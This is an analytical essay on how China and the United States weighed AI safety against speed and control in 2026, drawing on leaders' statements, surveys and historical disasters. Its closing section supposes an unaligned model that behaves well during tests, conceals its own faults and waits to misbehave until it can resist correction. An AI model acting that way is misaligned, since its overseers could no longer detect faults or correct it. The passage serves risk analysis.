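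Chen clearly fears AI, but the dangers he put first come from people using it, some of them American. His remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter rules for data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology. None of these would require a developer to check whether its model deceives people.

Lee concludes that Americans are debating safety against speed, while Chinese officials are debating control against speed. The security ministry and the CAC favour control, and the ministries carrying out the "AI+" plan favour speed. That plan aims for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The two debates are easy to confuse because the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control.

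Other specialists think the difference starts with how people in each country imagine AI. Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen of them for *How China Thinks About AI*. Sheehan told him that Americans fit every new development into a story about the approach of AGI, whereas Chinese leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". He said these leaders care more about AI than about any other technology, but chiefly as a way to improve other industries. If Sheehan is right, a serious accident could change their minds, but an argument about what superintelligence might do probably would not.

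China's laboratories may be more intent on building AGI than its leaders are. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that more Chinese firms are pursuing AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. Chorzempa thinks they expect American companies to solve the hard alignment problems first, so that they can borrow the solutions. A developer with that plan might worry about unaligned AI and still do little about it.

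### What American leaders said in the same months

Trump and Xi discussed AI repeatedly in 2026. After they met in Beijing in May, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation (Tian 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Unofficial contacts had helped prepare for the talks. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip they made to China about two weeks before the summit to present an American case about loss of control of AI.

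In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower AI development. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before Xi's state visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China felt the same way.

According to Lee, the two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither agreed to slow down. Xi said people must keep AI under control, and Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

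The two leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account again referred to AI remaining "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

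These exchanges make it harder to contrast a fearful Beijing with a careless Washington. Trump talked as though the danger were invented, but he accepted a channel for incidents, which would be pointless if nothing could go wrong. Xi offered no limit on Chinese development, even though he talked about losing control. The Americans were also thinking about competition. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent has said it will be "all over" if the United States loses AI to China, though Sheehan doubts this.

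### The Global Times and Anthropic's proposal

China and the United States both rejected Anthropic's call to slow down, each on the ground that it favoured the other. The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the *People's Daily*, attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, according to The Straits Times. China's foreign ministry also rejected the idea. Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China.

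Rivalry explains the newspaper's attack better than confidence that AI is harmless does. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, lists the steps of Amodei's plan in order: independent evaluators inside AI companies, regulation, coordination among democracies, and finally agreements with China. Carr objects that this treats China as the difficult final participant even though it already has an extensive system of AI rules. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to refuse any agreement on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. A government that greatly feared superintelligence could still refuse such terms, so the attack is weak evidence of how much Beijing fears it.

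Some people in China's industry combine the two feelings. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, wrote in a widely shared post that AI would probably match him within a year at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. He considered slacking off or even sabotaging the training, but decided that other companies would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in a translation by Zhang. He fears losing his work and seeing a few companies take control of the best AI, but does not appear worried that a DeepSeek model will escape.

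### Scientists, legal scholars and officials

In the October 2026 report that counted Chinese releases, SemiAnalysis also read 102 Chinese texts on AI published between 2023 and September 2026. It recorded whether each one discussed risks from frontier models or loss of control:

| Who wrote the text | Share that mentions frontier or loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|
| Technical scientists | 86% |
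| Legal scholars | 22% |
| Officials | 23% |

Only 13 of the 102 texts that mention the danger called for binding duties on the developers of frontier models. The people who best understand the danger are thus not the people who write the rules.

The percentages describe a collection of texts that SemiAnalysis picked, so they are not poll results. Scientists who write about AI safety are much easier to find in such a search than those who build models and never mention it, so 86 per cent is probably too high for Chinese AI scientists as a whole. Brief mentions also count, so Xi's Shanghai speech would be classed as an official text about loss of control because of a few words. Combining almost four years of texts may hide a recent change among officials, who had less reason to mention the subject before Xi did.

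Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is one of the scientists who want more control of AI. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could lead to human extinction, and he has since criticised governance for moving too slowly. His statements are better evidence of fear than of rivalry, because complaining about slow governance does not help China overtake other countries. But Zeng does not decide which models Chinese companies may release.

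*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese intellectuals have considerable leeway to speak while the leadership has not settled on a position, so what they choose to say is some indication of what they think. If so, a warning from 2023 is better evidence of its writer's own views than one published after July 2026, when anyone could quote Xi. The paper also allows that some may speak up partly to join an international circle of far-sighted experts.

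### China's AI safety institute network

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China. The award is computing's highest honour.

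These people are influential, and Singer and colleagues judge that they are genuinely concerned about catastrophe. But unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the association did not appear to be set up to test frontier models as of June 2025. Its main job was to represent China abroad. Some member organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, but outsiders cannot always tell how good those tests are.

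Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, think the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If so, the state was seeking influence rather than acting, as the founders did, out of fear of AI. The network could still be useful, because officials who later became alarmed would have experts to call. But a network built for international discussions has no power to delay a release. It is also only a partial answer to the question, raised in the 2025 forum discussion, of where China's equivalents of the Western institutes were.

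### A survey experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg used a survey company's online panels and set quotas for age, gender and education so that each sample resembled the national population.

The researchers showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which one they preferred. The proposals differed in up to three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Because the features were assigned at random, the researchers could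 work out how much each one raised a proposal's chance of being chosen.

Across the seven countries, people chose safety over innovation by a gap of 12 percentage points, about four times the gaps on the other two features. The Chinese and American results differed in several ways:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 2,036 | 2,012 |
| Whether AI needs regulation | Among the strongest support | Among the strongest support |
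| Safety or innovation | Leaned towards safety, but possibly by chance (p = 0.072) | Clearly preferred safety |
| Governments or firms | Governments | Governments |
| National or international rules | National | No clear preference |

The p-value means that if Chinese respondents had no preference, a lean at least this large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth because their countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of development.

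Public opinion in both countries therefore differs from what the leaders say. Americans clearly preferred safety, but their president dismissed the warnings. A later poll by the Associated Press and NORC, quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Chinese respondents preferred safety less strongly, although Xi said more about control than the American president did. American voters can vote against a president's party for ignoring them, so their views might eventually matter more to policy.

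The experiment included no questions about unaligned models. People who want protection from police surveillance or unfair dismissal by an algorithm would choose "safety" just as readily as people who fear superintelligence.

### Comparing answers given under censorship

Lundgren and Tallberg list three limits of their study: the choices are simplified, seven countries cannot represent the world, and opinions may change. They do not list self-censorship, which could affect the Chinese answers in particular.

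The design gives respondents some protection, because they choose between two packages of several features and never have to state an opinion about the government. When the packages differ in more than one feature, a single choice does not reveal which feature mattered. The direct question about whether AI needs regulation gives less protection. Agreeing that it does is the safe answer in China, where the state regulates AI and says that it should, so the strong Chinese support could partly reflect caution.

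One result suggests that Chinese respondents were not just repeating the official line. Chinese officials constantly call for global governance of AI, but the Chinese sample preferred national rules to international ones. The preference for governments over firms is harder to interpret, because a nervous respondent would choose governments. However, Americans, Germans and Britons had nothing to fear and chose the same thing.

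Censorship also affects what people know, which is a harder problem because anonymity cannot correct it. Someone who has read about AI mainly in media that praise Chinese industry could answer honestly and still answer differently than if he had read freely. The survey is reasonable evidence of what Chinese people currently prefer, but weak evidence of what they would prefer if they heard as much about AI's failures as Americans do.

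Published texts are more exposed to censorship than survey answers, because their authors sign them. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, wrote that AI might liberate the forces of production and lead to communism, then broke off with the remark, "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". If he was that careful when writing favorably about communism, other experts could easily decide not to publish a proposal to halt the country's leading laboratories. The 13 texts that call for binding duties may therefore understate how many experts want them.

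### When words are good evidence

A statement is better evidence of a belief if the speaker gives up or risks something by making it. Xi gave up nothing by asking for human control, nor did Trump by promising to win. An official at the CAC's technical centre risked more when he admitted in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional testing. Amodei's proposal is hard to classify, since a slowdown could reduce Anthropic's sales but could also protect its lead over companies that are catching up.

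Chinese companies have mostly made safety statements that carry less risk for them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the 2024 Seoul safety commitments, and others later joined a domestic pledge. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private. A company that publishes a bad result could lose customers and face awkward questions from officials, and Chinese developers rarely publish any safety results by the time they launch a model. Lee thinks they worry more about violating political content rules than about distant catastrophes, because a violation can put them out of business now.

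Leaders' statements are also useful when they help predict what a government will do next. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source and warned about loss of control. Officials let Moonshot publish Kimi K3's weights ten days later, and the export rules proposed in October provide automatic licences for open-source releases. His encouragement was therefore a good guide to policy, but his warning has so far been a poorer guide. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, predicted in DigiChina that the warning would probably lead to more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies could publish. The October rules require companies to register some releases, but the basic registration requires no safety test.

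Leaks predicted the October rules better than speeches did. In early July, three people told Reuters that the Ministry of Commerce was discussing foreign access to China's best models, which is the subject of the rules. Arcesati had already wondered whether talk of such controls came from concern about alignment or from fear of losing technology, and the criteria the ministries chose mostly fit a fear of losing technology.

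Trump's statements, by contrast, suggested less intervention than followed. His order of 2 June promised voluntary testing, but ten days later the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. In September he said he wanted to leave AI where it was, but by October his administration was running what one observer called a de facto licensing system. Someone who had listened only to the two presidents would have expected more intervention from Beijing that year, and less from Washington, than occurred.

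## How regimes have handled other dangerous technologies

Even a complete record of what the Chinese and American governments did about AI in 2026 would not show how much their political systems influenced their decisions, because the countries differ in other ways. China is a one-party state, but it also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, trails it in AI, publishes more of its models' weights and has fewer people working on AI safety. Any of these differences could help explain why Chinese officials allowed the release of Kimi K3 while American officials forced Fable 5 offline.

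China and the United States provide only one comparison, and any difference between them could explain the result equally well. Counting more releases does not help, because each new Chinese model comes from the same political system and the same chip shortage. Data from more countries would help, but hardly any others build frontier models. Researchers can instead follow one country through a change, or study older hazards that many governments have faced.

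People who study other dangerous technologies often observe that autocracies tend to act fast on threats they recognise but learn late of threats their officials would rather hide. If that is right, the argument from regime security holds only for dangers the leadership learns about in time.

### Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, seconds after its operators tried to shut it down. Control rods slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, but in this design graphite hung below each rod. When the rods were lowered from their highest position, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons, which briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core.

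Soviet engineers had found this fault three years earlier at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. A safety group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later established that the chief designer told the other plants with such reactors about it and promised to change the design, but never made the change. His organisation also planned to stop operators from raising the rods all the way, but apparently forgot. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The regulator was not independent enough to insist on a change. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), drawing on KGB files, describes reports that went to the Communist Party rather than to the responsible ministry or specialists.

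The leadership was also misinformed after the explosion. According to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the first official report to the Politburo said that the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the nearby city of Pripyat. A Soviet journalist later told the Central Committee that the radiation levels there had been known within an hour, but local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

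Once Soviet leaders understood how serious the Chernobyl accident was, they mounted an enormous response. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) recounts that the army sent 22,500 servicemen and made more than 18,000 flights. The leaders also kept hiding information. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and hospitals began discharging patients. In July the head of the official inquiry told the Politburo that the reactor was dangerous by design. The next month, Soviet experts omitted the fault in the rods from their account to the IAEA and put most of the blame on the operators.

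The flaw in Chernobyl's control rods did threaten the Soviet regime. Gorbachev wrote twenty years after the accident that it had opened the way to so much free expression that "the system as we knew it could no longer continue". But before the accident, nobody with the power to fix the rods saw them as a political threat, so the Party's interest in its own survival did not lead it to fix them.

American engineers made a similar mistake before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators had misread what was happening, as they later would at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn its customers, but it did not do so in time. But the American reactor had a strong containment building, and little radiation escaped.

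### The first weeks of COVID-19

By late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan were treating patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia. On 2 January, national television reported that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering". The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* cites internal bulletins showing that the national disease-control centre then registered no cases from local officials for almost two weeks, while hundreds of patients were arriving at hospitals across the country. It is unclear whether local officials failed to report the cases or national officials failed to record them.

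After officials concealed the SARS outbreak in 2003, the Chinese government tried to prevent another cover-up by building an online network that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing. But the political system did not change, and doctors still had reason to fear the consequences of using the network.

A Covid-19 case in Thailand on 13 January 2020 finally alarmed China's leadership. The next day, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January, the disease-control centre began its highest level of emergency response, but its emergency chief said on television that day that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. Xi Jinping did not warn the public until 20 January. Three days later, the authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

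More than 3,000 people caught the virus during the six days of public silence. One later paper estimated that warning the public a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds. Ray Yip, a former head of the US CDC's office in China, thought the delay was "not unreasonable" because officials were already doing the right things in private.

The outbreak threatened both the public and the Party's reputation. The memo about the teleconference stressed social stability before the year's main political meetings in March. Regime security therefore gave the leaders reason both to fight the virus and to keep quiet about it.

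The United States had nearly two months to prepare after Xi's warning and wasted much of that time, even though its leaders had the information that Chinese leaders had lacked in early January. Trump dismissed his staff's concerns, and the government sent out faulty test kits. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that an independent international panel found a lack of urgency in the early response in Wuhan and called February 2020 a "lost month" for the many countries that ignored the alarm.

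### He Jiankui and the rules that followed

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, twin girls whose embryos he had altered in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. According to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), an official investigation found that He had secretly organised the project since June 2016 and had used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. Scientists abroad had also known of his plans and had not stopped him.

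He Jiankui's experiment with gene-edited babies endangered the children but did not threaten the Party's hold on power. Before the scandal, He was the kind of scientist the state wanted. The central government had chosen him for its leading talent programme, and state television had celebrated his gene-sequencing machine. The website of the *People's Daily* praised the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article when scientists around the world condemned the experiment.

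The state then moved quickly. Investigators published their findings within two months, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because the 2003 guidelines he had broken carried no criminal penalty. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), lawmakers made it a crime in 2020 to implant an edited human embryo. The same reform effort produced a national ethics committee that covers AI as well as medicine and the life sciences, and the 2023 ethics review measures, which could apply to some autonomous AI systems. Zou and colleagues still find that several agencies have overlapping duties and none is clearly in charge.

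A recent death suggests that the new rules have had limited effect on what researchers disclose. In 2025 a six-year-old girl died after receiving experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the death was still undisclosed when it drew public attention in July 2026, and that the Shanghai medical university whose hospital had run the trial opened an investigation. The scientist lost his job that November, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. As with He, punishment came soon after publicity, which the rules had not produced.

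American researchers have also kept quiet. When 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in Pennsylvania in 1999, the news was public within weeks. Investigators then found that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the National Institutes of Health.

### China's airlines and nuclear plants

Chinese airlines were among the world's most dangerous in the early 1990s, when several crashes killed more than 100 people each. The government strengthened its aviation regulator with help from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, bought newer aircraft and punished airlines for accidents. From August 2010 to March 2022, Chinese airlines had no fatal crashes. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so the type of regime cannot explain the improvement.

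China's aviation safety record does not fit the pattern of late learning well. Regulators had to hear about many small faults to prevent large accidents, and evidently they did. Aviation may be a favourable case, because officials fly too, a crash is hard to hide, and foreign manufacturers and regulators share what they learn. Openness has not improved as much as safety. Three years after a China Eastern flight crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, the regulator had still not published a final report.

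Nuclear power is one of the best examples of Chinese leaders putting safety ahead of expansion. In March 2011, five days after a tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant, China's cabinet suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. It did not resume approvals until October 2012. In Japan, a democracy with a free press, the Fukushima plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster.

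China has reported no serious accident at a nuclear power plant. In 2021, however, CNN reported that a French company that had helped build the Taishan plant had warned the American government of a possible radiation threat there. The company said that the Chinese regulator was raising the radiation limits outside the plant to avoid closing it. The regulator denied this. The operator shut down the affected reactor that July to deal with damaged fuel rods.

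### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

Some people at Boeing had known about the danger for years. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, an employee asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

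After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded them on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. China was protecting its passengers from an American product during a trade war, so it had less to lose from grounding the planes than the United States did.

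The danger threatened passengers and Boeing's profits but not the American government. The free press and the courts did not prevent either crash, but they helped bring out the internal messages, test results and FAA estimate that document this case so well. No comparable record is available on the China Eastern crash.

### Deaths from disasters in many countries

Cross-national studies are a better guide than case studies to how often each kind of government fails, because case studies tend to cover famous failures. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn used annual disaster deaths in more than 50 countries from 1980 to 2002 to estimate how deaths varied with income, geography and institutions. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

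*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021), a review of the later research, likewise concludes that democracy and good government reduce vulnerability and that corruption increases it. The paper's own analysis finds that countries with larger public sectors are better at preventing harm from extreme weather. Democracy and an effective state may also depend on each other, since a competent ministry has to build the flood defences that voters demand.

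These results have several weaknesses. Democracies are richer on average, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effects of wealth and democracy. Disasters can also change regimes. Rahman, Anbarci and colleagues (2015) studied 160 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that deadly earthquakes pushed some towards democracy because people blamed the government. Earthquakes could also have the opposite effect by raising incomes in the longer run. Governments can also hide deaths, and China treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets until 2005. Missing deaths would make autocracies look safer than they are, so Kahn may have underestimated the advantage of democracy.

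Autocracies also differ from one another. In a 2011 study, Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper found that earthquakes killed more people in autocracies with weakly organised ruling parties, and in corrupt democracies. China's ruling party is among the most organised in the world, so the average autocracy may be a poor guide to China. Floods and earthquakes are also familiar dangers that no official can keep secret for long. These studies are therefore better evidence of how well governments protect people from known threats than of how soon they discover new ones.

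### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Journalists report hunger early, and politicians who ignore it risk losing elections. He mainly contrasted India, which has avoided major famine since independence in 1947, with China, where the famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people. Local Chinese officials had competed to report record harvests, and Sen noted that at the height of the famine the country's leaders believed they had 100 million more tonnes of grain than they did.

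The comparison between India and China also covers only two countries and has the same weakness. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess improved on it in 2002 by comparing 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, states with higher newspaper circulation gave out more food and spent more on relief. The states all belonged to one democracy, so differences between national political systems cannot explain the result.

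Critics point to possible exceptions to Sen's rule, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders reply that these democracies were not fully functioning or that too few people died for the events to count as famines. The second reply makes the rule harder to test, because a democracy that keeps deaths down then counts as a success by definition.

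Sen himself acknowledged that India's press, though good at reporting sudden starvation, paid much less attention to ordinary malnutrition and disease. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher normal death rate meant about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine caused in total. A free press therefore helps most with dangers that make a dramatic story.

### How well the pattern fits

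The delays in five of the cases can be split into the time before leaders, regulators or the public found out and the time before somebody acted decisively:

| Case | Delay before they found out | Delay before decisive action | Threat to the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl's control rods | 3 years | Months, after the accident | Yes, but recognised too late |
| COVID-19 in Wuhan | 2 to 3 weeks | 9 days, to the lockdown | Yes |
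| He Jiankui | 29 months | Less than 2 months, to the findings | No |
| Death in the 2025 gene-therapy trial | At least 6 months | About 4 months, to the dismissal | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | About 6 years | About 4 months, to the grounding | No |

Chernobyl and Wuhan fit the pattern well. The He Jiankui case fits only partly, because he was hiding the project from officials as well as from the public. China's aviation record does not fit. The longest delay in the table is American, and Boeing's managers kept quiet even though they worked in a democracy. People hide faults wherever revealing them would harm their own interests, but in an autocracy there are fewer ways for others to expose those faults.

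A case outside the table supports the argument from regime security more directly. China has long kept most of its nuclear warheads in central storage, away from the missiles that would carry them. This makes it harder for a rebellious or careless commander to use a warhead, although it also suits China's promise never to strike first. China's leaders understood the danger from such commanders from the beginning, without subordinates having to bring them bad news.

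### How an unaligned model differs

Like Chernobyl's control rods, an unaligned model could have a built-in fault that appears only in conditions nobody expected. Engineers might notice warning signs, and their managers might decide that fixing it would take too long. If so, the historical evidence about who passes on bad news applies fairly directly.

An unaligned model may behave well during tests and conceal its own faults, whereas a nuclear reactor's control rod behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Engineers could therefore report honestly to officials who wanted to know the truth, and all of them could still be wrong about the model. Free speech would not help much either, because employees would not know about the faults and so could not tell journalists.

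Outsiders also have fewer ways to notice danger from AI. Within two days, Swedish scientists had worked out most of what happened at Chernobyl from radioactive dust that had drifted 900 miles, and an infected traveller's arrival in Thailand alerted Beijing to the spread of COVID-19. An AI model running inside a Chinese or American laboratory leaves no such evidence outside it.

China's airlines became safe after a series of crashes that the regulator was able to investigate and use to make improvements. Developers could learn from minor AI incidents in the same way if they report them. But a model that waited to misbehave until it was powerful enough to resist correction might not cause any minor incidents first.
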